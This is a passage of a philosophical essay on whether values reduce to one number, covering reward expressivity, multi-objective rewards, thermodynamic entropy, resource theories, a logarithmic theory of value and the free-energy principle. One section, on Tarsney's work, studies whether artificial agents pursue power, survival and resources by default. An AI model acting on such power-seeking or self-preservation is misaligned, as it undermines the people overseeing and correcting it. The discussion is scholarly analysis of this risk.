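Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already proved that some tasks have no Markov reward. They call a rule that assigns an action to every state a policy, and one way they define a task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same expected total and every other policy earns less. (They count later rewards for less by a fixed discount.)

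One of their tasks has two states and two actions, and the agent has to use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a bathroom in turn, using a red or a blue cloth in each, and must not use the same colour in both. Over the robot's lifetime, the kitchen contributes K(red) or K(blue) to its total reward, and the bathroom contributes B(red) or B(blue).

The acceptable policies earn K(red) + B(blue) and K(blue) + B(red). The unacceptable ones earn K(red) + B(red) and K(blue) + B(blue). Both pairs have the same total, K(red) + K(blue) + B(red) + B(blue), so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both of the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal too.

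This limit on rewards depends on how the states are described. If the robot's current state included the colour it had used in the other room, a Markov reward could penalise a match. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to their timing axiom and mention later work by Abel and others that resolves it by constructing richer states.

Abel and colleagues also describe a task that requires a certain action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assumption, because the two policies lead to identical histories. That assumption seems reasonable for a cleaning robot, but it also excludes a person's aim to be someone who would return a lost wallet, even if they never find one.

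Tasks that no reward can express occur in random samples as well as in special constructions. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each setting in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward when one exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The reward may therefore depend on the agent's environment as well as its aim.

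### Weights, limits and separate rewards

In 2021, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis and claimed that maximising reward is enough to explain intelligence and all its associated abilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that intelligent agents have several conflicting objectives, and that combining them into one number can lose some possible trade-offs.

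Suppose a driverless taxi can follow three policies. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for punctuality, the second scores 0 for safety and 10 for punctuality, and the third scores 4 for each. The owner wants some of both, so prefers the third. If the policies are ranked by a weighted average of the two scores, the third always gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5, so no weights make the third policy best. Vamplew and colleagues add that no scalar can represent a lexical ordering, which is true when the first objective varies continuously.

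Vamplew and colleagues quote Silver and colleagues as holding that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward will also solve its special cases. They answer that scalar reward is itself the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

A single number can still represent the owner's aims in the taxi example, even though a fixed weighting of the two scores cannot. The owner could rank the policies by the lower of their two scores, and the balanced policy would win by 4 to 0. Silver and colleagues could accept this and say that the owner had chosen the wrong formula. That reply is harder to defend if the scores build up during a journey, because the lower of two running totals depends on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward would then need the state to include those totals.

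Limits on averages cause a deeper problem. Suppose the owner wants the taxi to be as fast as possible, provided that its average risk is no more than 1. A slow route has speed 5 and risk 1, and a fast route has speed 9 and risk 2, so the owner prefers the slow route. Now suppose that, whichever route is chosen, there is a 50% chance that the taxi stays parked instead, with speed 0 and risk 0. The slow option now has an average speed of 2.5. The fast option has an average speed of 4.5 and an average risk of 1, which is within the limit, so the owner prefers it. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such limits can conflict with their axioms. Extra memory doesn't help, because the limit applies to the average over all possible journeys, not to any one journey.

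According to Bowling and colleagues, multidimensional rewards can express more than scalar Markov rewards, but only by violating at least one of the five axioms. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent with good aims may break those axioms. Someone who thinks rational aims must satisfy them can accept that safety and punctuality are different and still insist on one number. But anyone who takes the owner's limit on average risk seriously will see the example as a reason to doubt the independence axiom.

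Vamplew and colleagues also give practical reasons for keeping objectives separate. An agent that learns about safety and punctuality separately can adapt quickly if its owner's priorities change, and it can explain which trade-off it made. These are good reasons for engineers, but Sutton's hypothesis could still be true, just as a household can record its spending on food and rent separately even though it pays for both in pounds.

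### Keeping the number by adding memory

Much recent work widens the range of aims a single number can express, often by letting the agent keep track of more. Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running quantity called a stock to the agent's state. Abel and Ho explain that this allows aims such as keeping a total within a range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which an agent whose preferences depend on its past still has a utility it can calculate one step at a time. With a habit, for example, consuming more today changes how much the same consumption will be worth tomorrow.

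Another extension covers agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) reconciles a standard equation for such agents with expected utility by letting the discount vary with the state and the action.

This strategy has limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) identifies objectives that no function from whole histories to real numbers can express, so even perfect memory would not be enough. It also reports a proof by Miura that rewards with several dimensions can't express every task.

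Where adding memory does make a single reward possible, Stocker's complaint about clever theorists applies, because the differences between goods are now in the description of the state. If visiting your sister earns a reward of 5 when you promised to go and 0 when you didn't, the reward is a single number, but you had to know that promises matter before you could write it down.

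## What does thermodynamics show about reducing many things to one number?

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and the direction of change. Milk mixes into coffee but never separates again, and a hot pan on a cold floor cools down instead of heating up. Physicists explain such facts with one quantity, entropy. The second law of thermodynamics is that the total entropy of a system and its surroundings never falls. Since one quantity explains so many different changes, one might hope that a single number could also capture the value of friendship, health and justice.

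*Utility and entropy* (De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues, 2001) finds an "astonishing similarity" between the economist's search for a utility function and the physicist's search for an entropy function. Both the economist and the physicist start with a preorder and look for numbers that reproduce it. The physicist ranks state Y at least as high as state X exactly when X can change into Y.

Economists and physicists have also made the same mistake. The economist John Hicks thought that every item in a strict ranking could in principle have a number. *A Survey on the Mathematical Foundations of Axiomatic Entropy* (Campión, Gómez-Polo and colleagues, 2018) corrects a 1967 theorem by Cooper, whose conditions for an entropy function were too weak to guarantee one. One counterexample to the theorem is lexical priority for research over teaching, where research can be any number from 0 to 1 and teaching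 is either 0 or 1. The argument about intervals still applies because it needs only two teaching scores.

### Ranking physical states

*The entropy concept for non-equilibrium states* (Lieb and Yngvason, 2013) builds entropy from a relation called adiabatic accessibility. A state Y is adiabatically accessible from X if we can change X into Y with no lasting effect on the surroundings, except that a weight may have risen or fallen. The process can be as violent as we like. For example, a falling weight can turn a paddle in a tank of water and warm it, so warm water is accessible from cool water. But we can't cool the water again if only the height of a weight may change elsewhere.

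Lieb and Yngvason give six conditions on this relation. Two of them make it a preorder, and the others are about combining systems:

- If we can change X into X′ and Y into Y′, we can do both side by side.
- If a change is possible, it is also possible for a system of the same kind that is twice as big, or any other size.
- Cutting a system in two and putting it back together makes no difference.
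- If a change is possible with the help of an arbitrarily small amount of something else, it is possible without help.

To guarantee that an entropy function exists, Lieb and Yngvason need the comparison property, or comparison hypothesis, as well as these six conditions. For any two states of the same material, at least one must be accessible from the other. This must hold even when part of the material is in one state and the rest is in another. The comparison property plays the same role for entropy as completeness does for utility. With it, the six conditions are enough for an entropy that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

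We can use a block of copper to show how to find this entropy. We measure temperature in kelvins, which start from absolute zero, and assume that warming the copper by one degree always takes the same amount of energy. We assign an entropy of 0 to a block at 200 K and 1 to a block at 800 K. To find the entropy of a block at 400 K, we look for a way to divide the copper between 200 K and 800 K that is interchangeable with the whole block at 400 K.

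The answer is half at 200 K and half at 800 K. A perfect engine run between the two halves takes heat from the hot half, passes some of it to the cold half and uses the rest to lift a weight. The engine keeps the product of the two temperatures constant, and 200 × 800 = 400 × 400, so both halves end at 400 K. It can also run backwards, lowering the weight and restoring the original temperatures. The block at 400 K therefore has an entropy of 0.5.

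This is almost how we found the banana's utility, except that shares of copper have replaced probabilities.

Both methods also assume that we can ignore whatever two options have in common. For lotteries, this is the independence axiom, which the owner of the driverless taxi had reason to doubt. *Entropy Meters and the Entropy of Non-extensive Systems* (Lieb and Yngvason, 2014) calls the physical version the cancellation law. If we can change one block while a second block ends up exactly as it was, we can make the same change without the second block. This is much harder to doubt, because leaving everything else as it was is part of what adiabatic accessibility means.

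Decision theorists often assume completeness. Lieb and Yngvason don't find its thermodynamic counterpart, the comparison property, physically compelling enough to assume, so they derive it for equilibrium states, which are roughly the states a system settles into when left alone. The derivation is the most difficult mathematics in their theory. It uses facts about simple systems, such as a gas with a certain energy and volume. For example, two states of the gas can be combined to get an intermediate one, its pressure varies smoothly, and bodies in contact reach thermal equilibrium. Equilibrium states have a single entropy scale because of these physical facts, and a preorder of some other kind need not have anything similar.

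### States with two entropies

Suppose we glue two equal copper blocks together with a thin layer that conducts heat slowly. One block is at 200 K and the other at 800 K, so the pair is not in equilibrium. Suppose also that we can only rub the blocks to warm them or wait for heat to pass between them.

The pair of blocks at 200 K and 800 K is not comparable with the same two blocks at 400 K each, because we can't get from either state to the other by rubbing or waiting. If both blocks start at 400 K, neither method can cool one of them to 200 K. If they start at 200 K and 800 K, their average temperature is 500 K, and we can't remove energy to lower it to 400 K. The same is true of every shared temperature strictly between 200 K and 500 K.

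Lieb and Yngvason define two entropies for such a state:

- The lower entropy, S₋, is the highest entropy of any equilibrium state from which we can make it.
- The upper entropy, S₊, is the lowest entropy of any equilibrium state that we can turn it into.

We can make the pair by starting with both blocks at 200 K and heating one of them by rubbing it, so the pair's lower entropy is 0. If we wait, both blocks reach 500 K, which gives an upper entropy of about 0.66 on the same scale. Any function that agrees with the entropy of equilibrium states and never decreases in a possible change must give the pair a value between 0 and about 0.66.

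If X's upper entropy is no higher than Y's lower entropy, we can change X into Y by going through equilibrium states. But if the two states' entropy ranges overlap, we may not be able to tell from them whether a change is possible. Lieb and Yngvason prove that the lower and upper entropies are equal for every state if and only if all the states are comparable, which is also exactly when there is a unique entropy.

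Whether states can be compared depends on the tools we have as well as on the states. If we can separate the blocks and run a perfect engine between them, the pair becomes interchangeable with two blocks at 400 K, and both entropies are 0.5. If we can't separate them, heat leaks through the layer while the engine runs, and some of the gap between the two entropies remains.

Lieb and Yngvason doubt that non-equilibrium states are comparable in general. If they were, a state with a strong flow of heat through it would have to be interchangeable with a state without one, and we would have to be able to turn the flow on and off reversibly. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that this is impossible. They also doubt that entropy has any meaning for an exploding bomb.

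We can still give every state a single entropy. An engineering textbook by Gyftopoulos and Beretta defines it by the most work we can extract from the state using a large heat reservoir. This number always lies between the lower and upper entropies. But if some states are incomparable, it may depend on which reservoir we use and on the system's final state, so it is partly a result of how we chose to measure.

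### Buying and selling states

Physicists also study currencies using resource theories, which specify the operations an agent can perform and rank resources by which can be turned into which others. In *Currencies in resource theories*, Krämer and del Rio (2016) define a currency as a set of resources in which any two items are comparable, so that we can order them by value. In addition, for every resource in some target set, there must be an amount of currency that can be converted into it and an amount, possibly worthless, that it can be converted into. Money is the everyday example, and a raised weight can serve as a currency in thermodynamics.

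The cost of a resource is the lowest value of currency that buys it, and its yield is the highest value it sells for, though the agent may only be able to approach these limits. The cost is always at least as high as the yield. Suppose a guitar cost £200 and yielded £300. You could then turn £200 into £300 by buying the guitar and selling it. This contradicts the assumption that £300 is worth more than £200, which requires that nobody can turn £200 into £300 with the permitted operations.

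You can tell whether some exchanges are possible from how much currency you need to make each thing and how much you can get from it. If you can get more currency from A than you need to make B, you can exchange A for currency and use that to make B. And if you can turn A into B, A must take at least as much currency to make as B, and you must be able to get at least as much from it.

Suppose instead that a guitar costs £300 and sells for £200, while a violin costs £350 and sells for £150. Nobody will give you a guitar for a violin, because you could then sell the guitar and get £200 for your violin instead of £150. Nobody will give you a violin for a guitar either, because you could then buy a guitar and swap it, getting a violin for £300 instead of £350. So even in a ranking based entirely on exchange, two things can be incomparable, with neither exchangeable for the other, although money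 buys both.

A currency is tight for a resource if the resource's cost and yield are equal and some item of currency can be exchanged for it in both directions. If the currency is tight for both A and B, we can turn A into B if and only if A costs at least as much as B, so one number is enough to decide every exchange between such resources. Krämer and del Rio point out that Lieb and Yngvason's equilibrium states are a currency. Rubbing can always warm copper, so cold copper is more valuable than warm copper. The glued blocks cost two blocks at 200 K and yield two blocks at 500 K, so the currency isn't tight for them unless we have the engine.

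Most resource theories in quantum physics have no known tight currency for everything. In one of them, work can't be used to create states with a quantum property called coherence. Krämer and del Rio suggest using two or more currencies there, which may or may not be exchangeable.

They call a currency fair if the price of a conversion doesn't depend on how much currency you already have. Shops can violate this by giving rich customers a discount or having no change for a large note.

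### Two distributions and no exchange

Incomparability can arise without heat flows or explosions, even in a system with three possible states that all have the same energy. If we know nothing about which state the system is in, each has a probability of 1/3, and the system is worthless as a resource. An agent can perform noisy operations, which add systems about which nothing is known, rearrange states reversibly and discard whatever is left over. When they turn one distribution over the three states into another, these operations amount to shuffling the states at random.

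Now compare two distributions:

- P gives the three states probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- Q gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

Random shuffling replaces the probabilities with averages of them, so it can't raise the largest probability or lower the smallest. It therefore can't turn P into Q, which would lower the smallest from 0.2 to 0.1, or Q into P, which would raise the largest from 0.5 to 0.6.

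*The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues, 2013) explains the general test, called majorization. For each distribution, we take the largest probability, then the sum of the two largest, and so on. One distribution can be turned into another if and only if its totals are at least as high as the other's at every step. P's totals are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and Q's are 0.5, 0.9 and 1. P leads at the first step and Q at the second, much as one job candidate led in research and the other in teaching, so neither distribution can be turned into the other.

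The usual single number for a distribution is its Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures uncertainty in bits. P has 1.371 bits and Q has 1.361. Noisy operations never reduce Shannon entropy, so they can't turn P into Q. But if we went by Shannon entropy alone, we would expect them to be able to turn Q into P.

Shannon entropy belongs to a family called the Rényi entropies, which differ in how much weight they give to likelier outcomes. For any order α except 1, the Rényi entropy is log₂(Σ *p*^α)/(1 − α), and as α approaches 1 it approaches Shannon entropy. At order 2, P has 1.184 bits and Q has 1.252, which reverses their ranking by Shannon entropy. Noisy operations can't reduce the order-2 entropy either, so they can't turn Q into P.

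Krämer and del Rio's costs and yields don't fully settle whether P and Q can be turned into each other. One currency they use here consists of uniform distributions over one, two or three of the states, which are more valuable the fewer states they cover. The cost of making P is a state known for certain, because a uniform distribution over two states has no probability as high as 0.6. The cost of making Q is only a uniform distribution over two states. Both P and Q yield nothing, since all three states are possible and shuffling can't rule any out. The costs rule out turning Q into P, but neither the costs nor the yields rule out turning P into Q.

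Sometimes a conversion becomes possible with a catalyst, a third system that ends exactly as it began. Brandão and colleagues give the example of a distribution with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. We can't turn it into one with 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 on its own, but we can with a two-state catalyst with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. No catalyst would help with P and Q, because the Rényi entropies would still rule out both conversions. So allowing more operations removes some incomparability, but not all of it.

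### Many second laws

When states differ in energy as well as in probability, the usual single number is thermodynamic free energy, the part of a system's energy that we can turn into work at a given temperature. It is

*F* = *U* − *TS*,

where *U* is the system's energy, *S* its entropy and *T* the temperature of the surroundings. An ordinary large system can change from one state to another without outside work if its free energy does not rise.

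The temperature of the surroundings acts as an exchange rate between energy and entropy. Suppose that, in some units, state A has energy 10 and entropy 2, while state B has energy 6 and entropy 1. At a temperature of 1, A has a free energy of 8 and B has 5, so A can change into B. At a temperature of 5, A has 0 and B has 1, so B can change into A. Even when a single number determines which changes are possible, as it does here, calculating it requires the temperature of the surroundings as well as the energy and entropy of each state.

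Brandão and colleagues found that one free energy isn't enough to determine which changes are possible in a small system. They define a free energy *F*_α for every α ≥ 0, based on how far the system's distribution is from the one it would have at the temperature of its surroundings. If we ignore coherence and allow catalysts, a change is possible if and only if none of these free energies rises. The ordinary free energy is the case where α is 1, so the ordinary second law is one of infinitely many.

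*F*₀ determines how much work we can reliably get out of a system, and the limit of *F*_α as α goes to infinity determines how much work we need to make it. *F*_α never decreases as α increases, so making the system takes at least as much work as we can reliably get out of it.

For large systems whose parts are only weakly correlated, all these free energies are nearly equal. We can see why by taking a million independent copies of P and a million of Q. In the copies of P, about 600,000 will be in the first state and about 200,000 in each of the others. All the likely sequences of states have roughly these proportions, so their probabilities are roughly similar. The Rényi entropies of a uniform distribution are all equal, so if we ignore the very unlikely sequences, the Rényi entropies for the million copies nearly agree.

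For a million copies, the totals are about 1,371,000 bits for P and 1,361,000 for Q. Chance typically moves these figures by less than 1,000 bits, much less than the 10,000-bit gap between them. We can therefore turn a million copies of Q into a million copies of P with negligible error, but not the other way round. Shannon entropy is thus a reliable guide for a million copies, although it is misleading for a single copy of each. We do have to allow the small error, because an exact conversion is impossible however many copies we have.

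Sagawa (2020), in *Entropy, Divergence, and Majorization in Classical and Quantum Thermodynamics*, explains that a single number also emerges for some large systems whose parts interact. But strong correlations can prevent this. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a million switches are all off or each set at random. The Shannon entropy is about 500,000 bits, the average of zero bits when the switches are all off and a million when they are random. The Rényi entropies range from 1 bit to 1,000,000. Ignoring unlikely outcomes doesn't bring them close together, because both results of the coin toss are likely.

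Physicists have proposed many other entropies for systems with strong correlations or a long memory. Korbel (2026) reviews them in *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* and concludes that the choice of entropy should depend on the system's structure and physical properties.

Which states can be turned into which also depends on how closely the catalyst must return to its original state. Brandão and colleagues show that if the catalyst can be as large as we like and need only come back almost the same, we can turn any state into any other. They compare this to embezzling a little from a very large fund. All states would then tie, so a single number could represent their order only by giving them all the same value. If the permitted error has to shrink as the catalyst gets larger, the ordinary second law returns.

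The free energies agree for a large system because it consists of many nearly independent parts. There is no obvious sense in which friendship and justice consist of such parts, so this gives us no similar reason to expect plural values to merge when a decision affects many people. A health service that funds a million operations can still perhaps rely on averages more than someone deciding whether to have a child.

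### Samuelson's warning

The economist Paul Samuelson warned students in *Economics: An Introductory Analysis* (1951) against the "muddled thinking" of trying to "reduce all values to ergs or energy units". He returned to the subject in 1960, in a passage quoted by Smith and Foley (2008), in *Classical thermodynamics and economic general equilibrium theory*. Samuelson had worked out the formal analogy between thermodynamics and economics and accepted it. But he saw no reason to expect economic versions of the laws of thermodynamics, and asked: "Why should 'utility' be literally identified with entropy, energy, or anything else?" (Whether every agent has a reason to want energy is a different question.)

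Smith and Foley find an exact parallel only for economies in which everyone's preferences are quasi-linear in some good, meaning that the worth of everything else, measured in that good, doesn't depend on how much of that good they have. If the good is money, this is close to Krämer and del Rio's idea of a fair currency. Real people are not like this, since someone who loses their job will usually pay less for a concert ticket than before. Because the exact parallel requires something like a common currency, it can't be evidence that one exists.

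*Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) goes further and defines an entropy and a temperature for whole economies, without strong assumptions about how rational individuals are. It uses them to work out how money and goods flow when two economies come into contact. This may turn out to be good economics, but it doesn't explain what is worth having.

Samuelson was right to keep the mathematics and reject the identification. The theorems apply to any ranking that meets their conditions, whether of copper blocks or careers. But anyone who infers from entropy that value has one scale must first show that all the options are comparable, which many pluralists deny. Lieb and Yngvason's derivation can't show this for careers, which have no pressure or temperature. For the same reason, the glued blocks are no evidence that two careers are incomparable.

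The evidence for comparability also differs between the two cases. If a physicist can't turn X into Y or Y into X, the states are incomparable with the tools available. But a person can choose between two jobs, and the university can make an appointment, even when the options have no ranking, so the choice doesn't show that they are comparable.

The idea of lower and upper entropies does carry over. Suppose the parent who was offered a better-paid job in another city would refuse £50 for each day away from the children and would accept £200, but has no settled view about amounts in between. An economist could set the rate at £120 without contradicting any of the parent's preferences. But the economist would then rank an offer of £130 a day above staying at home, which the parent has not done.

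## Is there a quantity that every agent values?

Samuelson objected to identifying utility with energy, but energy could still be something that every agent has a reason to want. Bacteria, people and steel mills all stop working without it. Money and power also help with almost any aim. A different proposal, from neuroscience, holds that all living things act to avoid surprise, in a technical sense, and that value is just the absence of surprise.

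### Counting the energy in things

The chemist Frederick Soddy argued in the 1920s that real wealth depends on a flow of energy, mostly from the sun, whereas debts are only numbers and can grow at compound interest forever. Later the ecologist Howard Odum measured products by their "emergy", the total solar energy that goes into them, directly or indirectly. A loaf of bread takes sunlight to grow the wheat and fuel to run the tractor and the oven, and Odum converted the fuel into an equivalent amount of sunlight.

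In 1980 the ecological economist Robert Costanza compared the energy that went into the output of American industries with the market value of that output. Outside the energy industries, the two were roughly proportional if he counted the energy behind labour and government services. Critics replied that including this energy comes close to assuming the result. The energy counted for a worker includes the energy behind whatever the household buys with its wages, so an industry that pays more in wages gets a higher energy total, and wages are a large part of most prices.

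Even if energy use matched prices perfectly, it would explain only prices, as Marx's labour theory tried to do, and not what things are worth to anyone. Digging a hole and filling it in again takes plenty of energy but usually benefits no one. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who thought economists should take thermodynamics much more seriously, held that anything useful must have low entropy, but that low entropy isn't enough to make something useful, since poisonous mushrooms have it too.

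### The logarithm of what you spend

A recent preprint avoids this problem by making value depend on the agent's goal as well as the resource. In the theory that Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, proposes, an agent divides a budget among several aims. If an aim has weight *k* and the agent spends an amount *e* on it, the aim contributes *k* ln *e*, and the total value is

*V* = Σ *k* ln *e*.

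Qian derives this from three assumptions. Each extra unit spent on an aim adds less value than the one before, the contributions of separate aims add up, and multiplying the amount spent by a given factor adds the same value wherever you start. By the last assumption, going from 1 hour of piano practice to 2 adds as much as going from 100 to 200, and logarithms are the functions that behave like this. Qian admits that a parallel assumption about adding amounts would have produced a straight line.

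Suppose you have 10 units of energy, and give health a weight of 3 and music a weight of 1. The best split is in proportion to the weights, with 7.5 units spent on health and 2.5 on music. This gives a value of 6.96, compared with 6.44 for an even split. At the best split, a little more energy would add 0.4 per unit whether you spent it on health (3/7.5) or music (1/2.5), so you can't gain by moving any.

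With weights of 1 and 3, you should spend 2.5 on health and 7.5 on music instead. The budget and the formula are the same in both cases, so the different split comes entirely from the weights, which already contain the exchange rate between health and music. Someone who can't say how health compares with music can't supply the weights, and measuring energy more carefully won't help them.

The logarithm also implies, oddly, that someone who cares even slightly about chess could never give it up entirely, whatever they gained elsewhere, because an aim's contribution falls without limit as spending on it approaches zero. Qian restricts the theory to aims with smoothly diminishing returns, which excludes all-or-nothing aims, such as building a bridge, and aims that one can satisfy completely, such as drinking enough water. The resource can be energy, money, computing or attention, but an agent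 who is short of both time and money also needs a rate of exchange between them.

Qian also uses gambling to argue for the logarithm. Suppose two horses are equally likely to win each race, a winning bet pays back double, and you have a tip that is right three times in four. Your money grows fastest in the long run if you bet 3/4 of it on the tipped horse and 1/4 on the other. You end up with 1.5 times as much money when the tip is right and half as much when it is wrong, for an average growth of about 14% a race. With a perfect tip, you would bet everything on the tipped horse and double your money each time. In general, the extra growth that a tip makes possible equals the information it carries about the winner. Qian credits the theory of such bets to the engineer J. L. Kelly, who worked it out in 1956.

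Qian tested this on ten small language models and three kinds of task, treating each model's answers as bets on the correct answer. On questions held back for the test, growth rose almost one for one with the information in the answers (the slope was 0.935). This suggests that better-informed bettors do better. But Qian had chosen correct answers as the aim in advance, just as the gambler had chosen money, so the results are no evidence about how to weigh one aim against another.

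### A price without a common value

Qian thinks value is relative to an agent's goal, and he does not claim that agents share a scale of value. He thinks agents with different goals coordinate through a shared price. An agent's shadow price is the value that one more unit of the resource would add, and it equals *K*/*E*, where *K* is the sum of the agent's weights and *E* is its budget. For the agent who cares about health and music, it is 4/10 = 0.4. Agents are supposed to trade the resource until their shadow prices are equal.

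But weights of 6 and 2 would lead to the same split between health and music as weights of 3 and 1, while doubling the shadow price to 0.8. If your neighbour's shadow price is 0.6, energy should go to your neighbour under weights of 3 and 1, but to you under weights of 6 and 2. Choosing between them requires comparing the size of your values with the size of your neighbour's, and Qian concedes that there is no way to do that.

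Ordinary market prices avoid this problem because they are rates of exchange between goods. If another apple is worth twice as much to you as another orange, doubling all your weights doesn't change that. So traders can agree on a price without comparing their values. But they can agree on the price of energy and still disagree about whether health matters more than music.

### Power, and two holiday vouchers

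Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others have argued that almost any final goal gives an agent a reason to stay alive and acquire resources. They call such aims convergent instrumental goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats most of them as forms of power, which he defines as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

In the simplest sense, you have more power if you can still do everything you could do before and something else as well. Tarsney proves that an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose this wider range. If the range grows in every direction, any such agent that cares about the outcomes at all is almost certain to choose it. More money, energy or computing may have roughly this effect, though Tarsney says this involves "quite a bit of idealization".

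Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives more power. Tarsney considers two further definitions that measure how much control an agent has, regardless of which outcomes it controls, but these also leave many pairs of options unranked. He wants a ranking that predicts which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing anything about how its goals arose, and he proves that no complete ranking by power can do this.

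His proof works for any number of outcomes from three upwards. Suppose you have won a holiday in Rome, Oslo or Cairo, and can pick one of two vouchers:

- The veto voucher lets you rule out one city, and a fair coin decides between the other two.
- The favourite voucher lets you name a city. You go there with probability 3/5, and to each of the others with probability 1/5.

Someone who would love two of the cities and hate the third has utilities of 1, 1 and 0, which makes the veto voucher worth 1 and the favourite voucher 0.8. Someone who would love only one city has utilities of 1, 0 and 0, which makes the veto voucher worth 0.5 and the favourite voucher 0.6. If the best city has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, the veto voucher is better exactly when the middle one has a utility above 1/3. Whether agents with unknown goals are more likely to want the veto therefore depends on how many of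 them value their middle option above that threshold.

Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser could do better, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome is nearly as good. He therefore thinks that power will be more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems if they have a real chance of nearly absolute power than if they live in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and usually rules out a quiet private life.

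Each of Tarsney's agents has a utility function, and so has its own single scale of value. But power does not give them a common scale, and when they all want the same thing, they want it only as a means to something else.

### Surprise as the opposite of value

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle starts from the fact that living things keep themselves within narrow limits. In *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, Friston and Ao (2011) define an agent by the states it tends to occupy. A fish spends its life in water, so being out of water is a surprising state for it.

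The surprise of an observation *s* is −ln P(*s*|*m*), where P(*s*|*m*) is the probability of *s* according to the agent's model *m*. An observation with a probability of 1 has no surprise, one with a probability of 1/2 has 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/100 has 4.6. To calculate this, an agent may have to consider every hidden cause that could have produced the observation, which is often too hard. Variational free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise:

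variational free energy = surprise + error in the agent's guess about the causes.

Suppose you see a wet pavement. Your model assigns a probability of 0.3 to rain and a wet pavement occurring together, 0.1 to a street-cleaning lorry and a wet pavement occurring together, and allows no other causes. The probability of a wet pavement is therefore 0.4, and its surprise is 0.92. Given the wet pavement, the probability of rain should be 3/4. If you guess 1/2, your free energy is 1.06. Correcting your guess to 3/4 lowers it to 0.92. To lower it further, you have to act, for example by going somewhere dry, so that you see something more probable under your model.

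Variational free energy gets its name from its mathematical form, an average "energy" minus an entropy. This resembles the thermodynamic formula *U* − *TS*, except that the energy is the negative logarithm of a probability. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) warns readers not to confuse it with thermodynamic free energy.

In *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) equate the value of an observation with ln P(*s*|*m*), the log evidence for the agent's model. This is surprise with the sign reversed. They object that conventional theories are circular, because optimal behaviour is whatever maximises value and value is whatever optimal behaviour maximises. They hope to avoid this circularity by explaining value through the agent's model, and the model through learning and evolution.

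### Turning wants into expectations

You can rewrite any utilities over finitely many outcomes as probabilities. Suppose tea has a utility of 0 and coffee has ln 3, or about 1.10. Raising *e* to these powers gives 1 and 3, and dividing by their total gives probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The logarithms of these probabilities are the original utilities minus ln 4, so average log probability, or log evidence, ranks every lottery over tea and coffee in the same order as expected utility. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) writes utility this way, as the logarithm of a prior probability. This describes wanting coffee as expecting coffee and acting to make the expectation come true.

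The conversion can fail when there are infinitely many outcomes. If every extra year of life adds 1 to utility, the powers of *e* add up to infinity, so we can't divide by their total to get probabilities.

Where the conversion works, it works equally well for a tea drinker, who gets a probability of 3/4 for tea. Lundh (2026) reviews, under the same title, the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, who hold that all creatures minimise free energy and differ only in their models. Everything that distinguishes a tea drinker from a coffee drinker, or a hedonist from a monk, is then in the model, and the principle gives all agents the same notation. We must already know the utilities of friendship and justice to write down their probabilities, and an agent with incomplete preferences has no single set of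 utilities to convert.

Friston and colleagues relate their approach to the complete class theorem, which implies that different combinations of beliefs and costs can lead to the same decisions. For example, if carrying an umbrella costs you 1, you will carry it when the probability of rain times the cost of getting wet is more than 1. A probability of 1/2 and a cost of 4 would lead you to the same choice as a probability of 1/10 and a cost of 20. Friston and colleagues use this freedom to move all the costs into the beliefs.

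Desires can be treated as beliefs, but the beliefs are then rather strange. A prisoner serving a life sentence may want to go home and be certain that he never will. To describe him, we need one set of probabilities for what he predicts and another for what he wants. Schwartenbeck and colleagues do keep the two apart, and they say that the probabilities representing goals are fixed, whatever the agent observes. Desires behave the same way, so it isn't clear what we gain by calling them beliefs. Lundh has a similar worry about the claim that bacteria believe their preferred states are likely to occur.

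Expectations can describe some behaviour that values can't, such as walking round and round a pond. If every step took the walker to a more valuable place, the starting point would have to be more valuable than itself. But an agent can expect to keep walking round. Friston and Ao conclude that a value for each state only partly specifies how an agent behaves. One could reply that the walker values the walking and not the places, which again keeps the single number by adding to the description of the state.

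### The dark room

One objection to the principle that agents try to avoid surprise is that they would then shut themselves in a dark room, where nothing unexpected ever happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in an imaginary conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, who plays the information theorist, presents it as a dilemma. If we can attribute any model we like to an agent, then whatever it does counts as avoiding surprise, and the principle is true by definition. Restricting which models we can attribute gives the principle a real prediction, but it then predicts that every agent should sit in the dark.

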